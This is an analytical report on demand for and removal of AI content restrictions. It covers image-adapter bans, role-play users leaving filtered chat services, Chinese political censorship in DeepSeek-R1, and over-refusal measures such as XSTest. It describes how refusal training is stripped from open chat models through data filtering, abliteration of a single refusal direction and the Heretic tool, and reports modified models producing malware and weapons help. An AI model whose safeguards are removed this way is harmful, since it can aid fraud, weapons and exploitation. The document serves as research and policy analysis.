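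The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images when a victim reports them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the law applies to people who post images and sites that host them, but not to people who share adapters or teach others to use them. An adapter can therefore remain legal to distribute in the United States even if it is a crime to publish the images people are most likely to make with it.

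### What deletion achieved

Users began saving models before Civitai had finished writing its rules. Wang and colleagues studied models for uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found far more new entries in April 2025 than in any other month. An archive that indexes models from other hubs accounted for 62% of that month's entries, and 79% of the archive's share dated from 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. When the ban on real people followed in May, Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work. The effort to save the banned models had already begun on Discord, and 404 Media found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

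Wang and colleagues also found that new uploads of harmful models to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Civitai's new rules failed. The study's definition of harmful combines the rules of seven hubs, so it includes a great deal of sexual material that Civitai still allowed. The ban on content depicting real people also came too late in May to have much effect on that month's figure. One would expect the total to stay roughly flat even if Civitai had enforced its new rules perfectly, as long as users kept uploading everything else.

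Cui and colleagues followed the links that 4chan users shared in early 2026 and found 1,451 working NSFW models, almost all of them through one archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still available to download. Nearly all had started out on Civitai or Hugging Face.

The 63% figure is not the survival rate of deleted models, because the researchers counted only working links, which excludes any model that had disappeared for good, and the archive exists partly to preserve what other sites remove. The share also depends heavily on which models are counted. Among the 8,318 harmful models that Wang and colleagues found on an archive of this kind, only 12% had been removed from their original host. The mix of models probably explains the difference. About 60% of those shared on 4chan imitated specific people, a type of model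 Civitai had banned outright, while the larger collection consisted mainly of general sexual content and copyrighted characters. Measuring the true survival rate would require listing the models on a hub before a purge and searching for each of them afterwards.

The 63% figure shows that many deleted models remained easy to get for the people most likely to misuse them. Deletion still caused some inconvenience. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that people "had to make private new ones" since Civitai's ban, and who could not find adapters for two celebrities. Mentions of models and other tools on that board rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers think may reflect people moving there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare this rise with the level before it.

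There is no sign that the wider activity shrank. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites that host sexual deepfakes. In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and one of the largest deepfake sites closed a week later. After these events, posts and requests for deepfakes rose above the level expected from the trend in other kinds of pornography on the same sites, and stayed above it. On one site the increase had begun before either event, so not all of it can be a reaction to them. Civitai's ban also fell within the study period, and the study cannot isolate its effect. The period ended before platforms had a legal duty to remove images, so the study provides little evidence about whether that duty works.

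Hubs have difficulty identifying forbidden adapters because an adapter is a file of numbers whose purpose is not visible. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that moderation still relies heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide, so a dishonest uploader can call a model of a real woman an invented character. Adapters may also matter less as the technology changes. Cui and colleagues found that video tools that start from a photograph are already common on 4chan. These tools need no separate model of the person, so a hub could delete every adapter that imitates a real person without affecting the users who ask for images of people they know.

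## Role-play users who left filtered chat services

In 2021 the best text models were closed, and their filters ran on company servers. Unlike Stable Diffusion's users, who could switch off its image filter, people who wanted sexual or violent stories could not remove the filter themselves. They could put up with it, try to trick it or leave. Some who left turned to open models, first through a rival company and later on their own computers.

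### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

In December 2019, the Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. The game first ran on an OpenAI model that anyone could download, and in July 2020 it added GPT-3, a stronger closed model. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. For nine months, players had a leading model with few restrictions, and many used it for erotica. One player, who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories, examined 188,000 adventures from April 2021. About 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex.

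That month OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children and told Latitude to act. On 26 April Latitude turned on a filter without announcing it. Latitude intended to block only sexual content involving minors and promised to keep allowing consensual adult sex, violence and swearing.

The players who complained publicly mostly accepted the filter's aim but objected to how it worked. Some told Wired that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and another about a mother who could not hug her children goodbye. Players also learned that staff would read private stories the filter had flagged, and might then look through that player's other stories. One player had been using the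 game to cope with having been sexually abused as a child. Utah Business quoted another player who did not object to the ban itself but expected the restrictions to keep expanding.

Latitude later conceded most of the players' more respectable objections to its filter, although people who want erotica have a motive to offer such objections. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company admits that it rushed the filter, that false positives hampered even players who accepted the policy, and that its software banned some people by mistake. Its training data also contained unsafe material, so the model sometimes wrote forbidden content unprompted, and players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Players' fears about privacy proved justified too. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook,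 they came from a contractor labelling data for an OpenAI supplier.

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) adds that the company agreed with OpenAI on a new approach that let players continue after their text triggered OpenAI's filter.

By then they had an alternative in NovelAI, which a group of programmers had started in late April. Utah Business reported that its Discord server grew from zero to over 6,000 members within days. The service opened to subscribers on 16 June, 51 days after Latitude's filter appeared, and users could import their old stories. NovelAI's documentation describes its model, Sigurd, as a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. According to NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the user's browser encrypts stories before storage so that staff cannot read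 them, although text reaches the servers unencrypted while the model processes it.

CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing, reported on a promotional page that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers after about three months. Even a rough subscriber count is useful evidence of demand, because subscribers pay. At NovelAI's current minimum price of $10 a month, 10,000 subscribers would spend $100,000 a month, whereas Civitai's bounties paid out about $27,000 in 15 months.

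These subscribers had switched from one hosted service to another. NovelAI kept its fine-tunes on its own servers, so most of them did not run a model themselves. The open model, GPT-J, mattered because OpenAI could not impose conditions on a company that used it. EleutherAI had released GPT-J without refusal training, so the subscribers had no refusals to remove.

### Character.AI and Pygmalion

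Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people chat with characters that they or other users have created. It blocked sexual replies and showed a notice about its guidelines instead. In January 2023 the company said it would not support pornography "at any point in the future" (PiunikaWeb, 2023). In the same statement, it promised a broader range of characters, since villains "should not always be calm and polite". This suggests that Character.AI's restrictions, or the way it had trained its model, were also spoiling ordinary fiction.

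A petition for an optional NSFW mode collected over 20,000 signatures in three months. Some users said they would pay for one, some exchanged tips for getting past the filter, and some looked for another service. Complaints continued in 2024, when users told 404 Media, for its article *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, that characters had become curt and less intelligent and that developing a storyline took more effort. A change of model could have caused this as easily as a stricter filter.

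Volunteers were already building a replacement when the company made its January statement. The file history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* refers to a logbook entry of 11 January 2023. The model was another fine-tune of GPT-J, and PromptLayer describes its training data as a small collection of conversations, some of them partly machine-generated. Chats that people had saved from an existing chatbot would fit that description. The model's Hugging Face page recommends that users first describe a character and then add the conversation so far, which closely imitates what Character.AI offered. *I might be a bit late to the party*, a forum post announcing Pygmalion-2 later that year, describes the earlier model as well known for "(lewd) roleplay". Pygmalion-2's makers had trained it on both sexual and non-sexual role-play.

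Other volunteers wrote the software for chatting with the models. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* describes SillyTavern, a program that runs on the user's computer, loads a character from a file and connects to a model of the user's choice. People share hundreds of these characters for free on Chub.ai. A character usually consists of a paragraph of description, a greeting and a few sample messages, so people could contribute without knowing how to program.

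Janitor AI, a commercial site, launched on 1 June 2023 using OpenAI's technology. Its founder, Jan Zoltkowski, told Semafor that it had a million users within 17 days (*The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*, 2023). After OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter in July, Zoltkowski began training an open model on the best exchanges between users and the site's characters.

Many Janitor AI users, however, did not want an open model. Some connected their own OpenAI developer accounts to the site, at the risk of a ban. One had already lost an account and planned to open another if it happened again. A character maker who spoke to 404 Media called the large closed models "Gods of RP" (role-play), and another said local models took ten times the effort. Local models offered privacy and assurance that nobody could cut off access. For many role-players in 2023, an open model was a second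 choice, which they turned to after a company had banned them or lost their trust.

Character.AI has since given its users more reasons to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s that November, while it faced lawsuits over harm to young users and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. 404 Media found hundreds of complaints in 2026 about new filters, age checks and advertisements. Nobody has counted how many of these users moved to open models. PygmalionAI's website, which offers "unrestricted" models, advertised about 101,200 users in 2025. Character.AI was getting over 100 million visits a month within six months of its launch, so even allowing for repeat visits, only a small fraction of its audience can have gone to Pygmalion.

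### How much role-play runs on open models

The most cited measure of current demand comes from OpenRouter, where Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed. The figure depends on how they sorted conversations. Software assigned each sampled prompt to categories devised by Google, using at most its first 1,000 characters. The researchers then counted role-playing games, adult material and some creative dialogue as role-play, and most other fiction as literature. Because a role-play prompt usually begins by describing the character, the label tends to reflect how someone set up a conversation rather than where it went.

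Across open and closed models, 58% of role-play text was classified as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult material. If the 15.4% figure also holds for open models alone, labelled adult material made up about 8% of their text. The real share of sexual content is probably higher, since a fantasy adventure can turn sexual long after its first 1,000 characters. Long chats also account for a disproportionate share of the total, because chat software normally resends the earlier conversation with every new message.

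The 52% covers open-weight models of every kind, including those with their refusals intact, so it doesn't measure demand for uncensored models. DeepSeek's models, which come with refusal training, processed more text than any other developer's open-weight models, and role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of their use. Closed models still processed 42% of all role-play text in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models gained ground because their content filters are weaker, but they did not test whether price could explain the shift instead. Role-play was one of the cheaper uses on the service, and someone who chats for hours every day has good reason to choose an inexpensive model.

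OpenRouter is a single routing service, so its data also excludes people who run models at home or chat on Character.AI's own site. The sorted sample leaves out customers who declined to share data, and these probably include people who left a hosted service because strangers might read their stories. The data could therefore overstate role-play's share of overall open-model use and still miss many of the most committed role-players.

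No newer figure for role-play's share seems to have been published, and the market has changed a lot since the last one. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), the volume of text from the leading developers' models grew 11.1 times in the year to April 2026. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight share of text at 69.1%, up from about a third in late 2025. Programming was already growing fast in 2025, so role-play's share of open-model text may have fallen even if people now write more of it.

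In public code, however, role-play appears to be a minor use of uncensored models. 10a Labs found uncensored models in 1,643 applications, of which only 92, or under 6%, were for sexual role-play (76) or storytelling (16). The most popular of the 92 had 81 stars.

The two measures disagree mainly because a role-player rarely needs a new application. One program, such as SillyTavern, can serve any number of people with different characters, but it counts as one project however much text they produce. People can also role-play with general-purpose chatbots, which made up 37% of the applications. The 10a Labs categories leave out role-play that isn't sexual, which probably accounts for much of OpenRouter's total. Programmers who publish code may also be more inclined to build security tools than companions. Neither source measures how many people use uncensored models for role-play.

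### Whether role-play created the first steady audience

There is fairly strong evidence that early demand for unrestricted text models came largely from people who wanted fiction and role-play. Thousands of people were paying for fiction from an open model by the summer of 2021, and Pygmalion had a following in early 2023, before general-purpose uncensored models became common. The interest also lasted. PygmalionAI later released a third generation, built on a model that the French company Mistral published in 2024, and described the permissive licence as part of its promises to "those who have been with us since the beginning". There is little sign that a comparable early community formed around dangerous information.

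That absence is weak evidence, though, because people who want help with fraud or weapons have good reason not to sign petitions or talk to reporters. The limits of early models may matter more. GPT-J could write a passable love scene, but its technical instructions were unreliable. Role-play may have come first partly because it was one of the few things a small open model did well enough that people kept using it.

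The claim is weaker for uncensored models in the strict sense. GPT-J had no refusals to reduce, and Pygmalion's makers built their third generation on Mistral's base model instead of the version trained to follow instructions. They were adding a skill to models that had few restrictions, or none, so their work can't show which restriction a community removes first. But by the time developers began to publish chat models with refusal training, people who disliked refusals already had the software, the shared characters and some experience of fine-tuning.

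Role-play was not the only early attraction. GPT-4chan, the model trained on hateful posts, appeared in 2022, before Pygmalion, although Hugging Face soon blocked access to it. By the time of the 10a Labs survey, security tools made up 16% of the applications, almost three times the share of sexual role-play and storytelling. These shares are little evidence of who came first, but they mean role-play can't be assumed to drive most of today's development.

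Role-play and dangerous uses also partly overlap. According to 404 Media, some of Chub.ai's characters involve scenarios of rape, incest, sexual impersonation of real people and the grooming of minors. Latitude's filter had targeted sexual content involving children, and some of the players who left presumably wanted that content. Their number is unknown, since few would have given that as their reason for leaving.

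## Removing refusals from chat models

Open chat models first learned to refuse almost by accident. In early 2023, programmers took base models such as Meta's original Llama, which could continue a text but was poor at answering questions, and trained them on conversations they had generated with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had refused some requests in those conversations, so the new models copied OpenAI's restrictions along with ChatGPT's conversational skill. People who had been using GPT-J for fiction now had better models, but these sometimes refused their requests.

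### Hand-made versions in 2023

Eric Hartford, a programmer who later created Dolphin, a widely used family of uncensored models, was one of the hobbyists who set out to remove these refusals. His essay *Uncensored Models* describes how he searched the shared training conversations for refusals and biased answers, deleted as many as possible and repeated the original training on what was left. He adapted a program that others had already written to do this for a different model. In one example from the data, a user playing a spy asks for help hiding a short message in a list of quotations about success, and the chatbot declines to assist with espionage.

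Complaints about over-refusal became more common after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with its own refusal training. XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published that year, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. With Meta's standard instructions, Llama 2 refused more than a third of these prompts outright. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke this mistake, so the rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower.

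Hartford gives four reasons for making uncensored models. First, ChatGPT's restrictions reflect American law and popular culture with a liberal slant, and other groups should be able to have models that suit them. Second, refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and curiosity about dangerous subjects. Third, a program on someone's own computer should do what that person wants. Fourth, anyone who wants to build a different set of restrictions needs an unrestricted model to start from. Hartford also lists "sexy stories and the lulz" among the benefits of uncensored models, but accepts that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs.

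Only the second reason has much to do with over-refusal. Someone who objects on grounds of ownership would still object to a model that refused only truly dangerous requests, so developers could not satisfy everyone by making refusals more accurate. The comments under the essay are too few to measure anything, but they show that the audience was mixed. One reader wanted an uncensored model for programming, and another accused Hartford of inventing principles to justify erotic role-play.

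Models with their refusals removed could still answer the same question differently. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports a test that asked chat models why some races have lower IQs. ChatGPT refused to answer. An uncensored WizardLM model called the subject controversial but said there was "some evidence", while an early Dolphin model rejected the premise, saying that scientific research did not support it.

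According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, later commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. That version reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Community accounts repackaged it 73 times, and 77 public code projects use either the model or the company's service. The commission is better evidence of demand than a hobbyist's upload because the company must have expected customers to pay.

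### How abliteration and Heretic made removal cheaper

Hartford's method required suitable data and a full round of training. A 2024 discovery made both unnecessary. A language model internally represents the text of a prompt as long lists of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that in each of 13 popular open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, one pattern in those numbers, called a direction, governs whether the model refuses. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

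The researchers wanted to understand how refusal works, which nobody had explained well. Hobbyists turned their finding into abliteration. People usually write removal tools to meet user demand, but abliteration is an exception because the crucial step came from research with a different aim.

Abliteration required programming and some knowledge of a model's internal structure until November 2025, when Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's free program Heretic automated it. According to 10a Labs, the number of accounts producing uncensored models then grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055 by early March 2026. People who used Heretic were also more likely to publish again, as about 49% of them published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

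Removing refusals does not always work well. On Hacker News, hleszek thought refusals were now a solved problem, but jakkos had found that every abliterated model they tried was less capable than the original and still refused many requests or answered them with nonsense. akersten added that developers now train models to spread refusal out so that it no longer depends on a single direction. These are three people's impressions. Casper and colleagues found that brief further training defeats even refusal training designed to resist tampering, which suggests that such defences make removal harder without preventing it.

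### Growth in supply and growth in use

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs' study, the fullest account of what followed, found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The number of copies varied widely. One account's originals had more than nine copies each, and without them the average falls to about 1.9. People mostly modified small models, and 41% of all entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that an ordinary computer can run.

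10a Labs argues that repackaging makes the removal of refusals permanent in practice, because copies remain in other accounts and formats after a hub deletes the original. That is plausible, and adapters survived in the same way after Civitai's bans. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of the second-largest repackager, which had published 936 copies. This is the study's best test of the claim, but it is incomplete because 10a Labs says the copies persist elsewhere without counting how many.

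Heretic's effect on supply is easier to see, though the tool probably does not explain the whole rise from about 89 originals a month to about 338. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, other methods produced roughly 150 a month, well above the earlier average. Output may already have been rising before November, which would make the average for the previous 22 months too low a baseline. Some of the other originals may also have been made with Heretic, since 21% of originals do not indicate the method used and another 17% mention abliteration without naming a tool.

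Later counts show that the supply kept growing, but they use different labels and cannot be combined into a single series. Alice (2026), a security company's April report, counted over 4,800 models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face. At the end of May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July, but that figure also includes models labelled "uncensored" or "heretic".

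10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up months before Heretic was released. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, the popular program for running models at home, which by then let programmers add an uncensored model to a project with very little work.

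Heretic was not the original cause, but demand may not be the only one. Easier installation also reduces the effort required, though at a later stage. Ordinary AI applications were multiplying in 2025 too, partly because AI tools had made programming easier, and 10a Labs did not compare the two growth rates. If uncensored applications only kept pace with the rest, their increase is weak evidence that demand for avoiding refusals grew.

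The applications people built give a better idea of what they wanted. Of the 1,643 applications, 16% were for document processing and only nine were dedicated malware generators. Others included chatbots, security tools and role-play projects. The document tools are the most surprising group, because sorting or summarising files seldom requires forbidden content. Their makers may have wanted reliability, since one mistaken refusal can interrupt a long automated job, but 10a Labs did not ask them.

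10a Labs classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include legal erotica. There was no category for harmless applications, so a private diary assistant could at best count as ambiguous. A language model made these judgements in a single pass, and nobody measured how often it was wrong. The 25% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of projects that look dangerous, and it does not measure how many people use them.

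Most of the applications had few stars. Together they had a little over 11,600, about seven each, and those built on models from one prolific account had 4,264 of the total. Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, had more than 17,800 by April, according to Alice. Stars are easy to give, but programmers evidently found the tool more interesting than almost any application built on models with refusals removed.

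Downloads also suggest that a sizeable minority is interested in uncensored models. In September 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads for its 8,608 uncensored repositories, though about a tenth had no download figures. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The uncensored repositories were about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face, and five accounts supplied 60.6% of the uncensored downloads.

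### What uncensored models answer

To test whether these models work as labelled, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The prompts covered fraud, disinformation, discrimination, dangerous instructions and breaches of European or Chinese rules, and nearly all were direct requests without trickery. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied at least partly, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. Results were more uneven on the prompts about Chinese rules.

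The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One poorly restricted DeepSeek model, which complied with 39%, raised the unmodified average. The other four averaged about 14%. Among the modified models, size had no consistent effect on compliance, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others five times as large.

The gap is too wide to be an accident of sampling, but the average compliance rate of 80.0% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj chose one model from each family, favouring large and recent ones that seemed to have been modified to reduce refusals. The full collection also includes role-play models that may never have refused requests. Even the "uncensored" models tested failed to comply with a fifth of the requests on average. About 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense, which the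 unmodified models never produced. That share is small, but a test made up of unsafe prompts doesn't measure how well a model still does ordinary work.

Compliance with harmful instructions, which include phishing and other fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for prompts that asked for biased or discriminatory content, which the modified models answered much less often than any other kind.

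Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may not make bias a priority, and that their fine-tuning data mostly covers other subjects. On that view, demand shaped which safeguards they removed. Models stopped refusing to give fraud instructions because makers cared about removing those refusals, or at least covered them in the data, and restrictions on bigotry lasted because few people minded them.

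Another explanation fits equally well. A model can withhold a biased answer by disagreeing with the question instead of refusing, as the early Dolphin model did when asked about race and IQ. Suppressing refusals would leave that behaviour in place, because it comes from what the model has learned to say about the subject. Comparing abliterated models with fine-tuned ones could help distinguish the explanations. Abliteration suppresses refusals without training on new examples, so if bias restrictions lasted equally well in both groups, the makers' choice of training data would not be the reason. The published results by subject combine the two methods, so they don't allow this comparison.

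The choice of models to modify is similarly hard to interpret. Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% of uncensored repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj infers that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. That would mean the difficulty deterred people who wanted to modify Phi. But hobbyists may have preferred other models, and the study did not compare Phi's share with its popularity. Over the same period, Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Google Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%, while both were becoming more popular for reasons unrelated to refusals.

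### Bundled removal

Someone who uses Heretic over a trivial complaint can remove other refusals along with the one they dislike. A person annoyed that a model won't write a rude joke may publish a version that also answers questions about weapons, and thousands of people can then spread it even if none of them wants those answers.

Removing refusals can disable many safeguards at once. The law firm Akerman describes an investigation in which a Financial Times journalist used Heretic to modify Meta's Llama 3.3. The modified model answered questions about biological agents and produced working malware, both of which the original had refused to do. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 helped with chemical weapons and credit card theft and produced child exploitation content. Even among committed opponents of censorship, most would want to keep the restriction on child exploitation content,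 but the change removed it without targeting it.

In 2023, it was less technically necessary to remove all refusals together. Hartford worked from a list of training examples and could have deleted the refusals about fiction while keeping those about bombs. He aimed to delete as many as possible, in line with his view that knowledge is not illegal and that the user is responsible for what follows. Abliteration made removing all refusals the easy option even for people who did not hold that view. Arditi and colleagues' finding suggests a reason, since suppressing a single direction would affect refusals on every subject if they all depend on it.

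Some modified models are aimed at one kind of content. The most popular sexual role-play application in 10a Labs' data uses a model its maker trained specifically for explicit content. It is unknown whether that model still refuses other requests, because the study sorted models by whether someone had reduced their refusals, not by which refusals remained. Counting the models that have lost only one kind of restriction would give the best available evidence of what users most want removed.

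Demand seems to explain why people remove refusal training from chat models, and the method of removal explains much of what is lost with it. The near-total loss of refusals on fraud in Sokhansanj's test is not evidence that people wanted help with fraud, because it is equally consistent with users wanting help writing novels.

### How soon refusals disappear after a release

Few sources report exactly how long after a model's release its first uncensored version appeared. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj both collected publication dates, but neither published these intervals. Sokhansanj's monthly figures show waves of new uncensored models after major releases, beginning with Llama 2 in the summer of 2023 and Mistral's first model that autumn, and a slowdown in 2025, when fewer notable models appeared. This suggests that the makers were waiting for new models to modify and that removal took weeks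 or months at most, but the data are too coarse to say more.

Removing refusals has taken very little time since Heretic came out. The Financial Times journalist needed less than ten minutes for Llama 3.3, according to Akerman. The model had been available since December 2024, so this figure doesn't show how soon after a release removal happens. Weidmann told the newspaper that he had also removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, then Google's newest model. One Heretic user in 10a Labs' data published versions of 72 different base models in 79 days. This pace fits hleszek's estimate that an uncensored version follows a release within "a few days", though that is only one user's impression.

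The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August a start-up launched a commercial version without many of the safeguards. That was at most 30 days after Z.ai's release. Hobbyists may well have removed safeguards sooner, since they didn't have to prepare a product for sale.

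Abliteration removes several restrictions at once, so these times can't be used to rank the restrictions within refusal training. A popular model will probably lose its refusals sooner than an obscure one, even if its users find the refusals less irritating.

### Whether uncensoring is legitimate

Weidmann defends Heretic by comparing AI with a search engine. He told NPR that models are tools for processing and retrieving information, so it is unsurprising that criminals use them like everyone else. His larger argument is that a very small number of companies have the power to decide what is acceptable to ask, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". If only powerful people had unrestricted models, he argues, existing power structures would become permanent. He is also working to keep Heretic available in case hubs start removing abliterated models.

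The argument about power has some merit, because a government or large company can modify an open-weight model privately or train its own. A ban on publishing uncensored models would therefore mainly affect people without those resources. But the argument supports wide access to capable models more clearly than the removal of every refusal. A citizen who wants to check official claims or write political satire gains little from a model that will help a stranger make a chemical weapon. Weidmann would presumably reply that someone has to decide what models should refuse, and that whoever decides has the power he objects to.

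He has also said that most of the demand for abliterated models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. The available evidence doesn't establish this. General chatbots are the largest group of applications in 10a Labs' data, and the cybersecurity tools include both defensive and offensive ones. But the data would miss much of this research use, because a researcher who downloads a model for an experiment has no reason to publish an application.

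Chat models with their refusals removed have some legitimate uses. Alan Woodward, a security expert who thinks publishing them freely carries obvious risks, accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security services, told NPR that they are also useful for catching criminals. The police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks, according to Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska that the US Department of Homeland Security supports.

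Hunter is nevertheless one of the critics. In April 2026 NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives, and the models' manner disturbed him most. Some responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and he worries about the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. Critics usually object to the dangerous information such models provide. Comparing the models to a search engine does not answer Hunter's objection, because search results contain no praise for the person searching. His objection also applies to some unmodified chatbots, as OpenAI's trouble with the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

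Other critics stress that nobody can reverse a release. Hadley (2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism, makes this argument in *Guardrails Under Test*. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, makes it too, and told Stokel-Walker that the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks.

The dispute depends most on how much harm uncensored models have caused, and the evidence for that is anecdotal. NPR found people on X who said they had used abliterated models for pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. None of these cases shows that an attack or fraud succeeded because of such a model. This lack of proof is not very reassuring, because people run the models privately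 and developers have no record of how they are used.

何 reports that Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, wants a middle way between models that their developers control entirely and models with almost every restriction removed. He has called for research into customising a model while leaving some safeguards in place. That might satisfy a novelist or a security researcher who needs a model to discuss a few restricted subjects. Hartford also wanted people to choose their own restrictions, but thought they should start from a model that had none, so Arditi's approach would not satisfy him.

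## Removing political restrictions from Chinese models

Hobbyists who remove refusals from a chat model usually remove them on every subject. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity made a narrower change when it published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity openly presented the change as an improvement.

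### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before opening it to the public. The internet regulator then audits how models answer political questions, and companies that break the rules face penalties under existing laws. CEIAS, a research institute, reports that technical standards, the latest in force since November 2025, list violations of socialist values as a safety risk alongside discrimination.

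Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% and GPT-4o refused none. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main reason. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study that predated the rules, refused only 10%. The rules are the most likely explanation, although one early model is weak evidence and the researchers stress that they have not proved a causal link.

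A company could meet some of these requirements with an external filter on its own servers, which would not affect people who download the model. DeepSeek's restrictions were also in R1's parameters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) write that they believe R1 was the first model to keep such political restrictions when people ran it privately.

### Refusals and official answers

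R1 withheld information in two ways. It said it could not answer when Naseh and colleagues asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. When they asked about the background of Taiwan's independence movement, it gave a long answer saying that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times".

The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a standard pro-government statement to 97.3% of these and refused the other 2.7%. Pan and Xu found a much higher share of refusals with different questions, so the balance depends on the test. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to translate or summarise articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet.

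Alibaba's Qwen models were less consistent. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, mostly about Tiananmen, although the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter. TechCrunch reported that Qwen 2.5 72B answered political questions readily in English but answered only about half of them in Chinese (reprinted by BusinessGhana as *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*). *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave both Qwen3 Max and R1 zero in both languages on a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty.

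### How Perplexity made R1 1776

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Perplexity's version followed about a month later. Hobbyists may have published modified versions sooner.

In its announcement, which Ollama reproduces, Perplexity said it had to deal with R1's bias and censorship before it could use the model's reasoning ability. Its example was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer restated the Chinese government's position and did not address the financial question. That answer is useless to an investor, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to change the model, regardless of its views on free speech.

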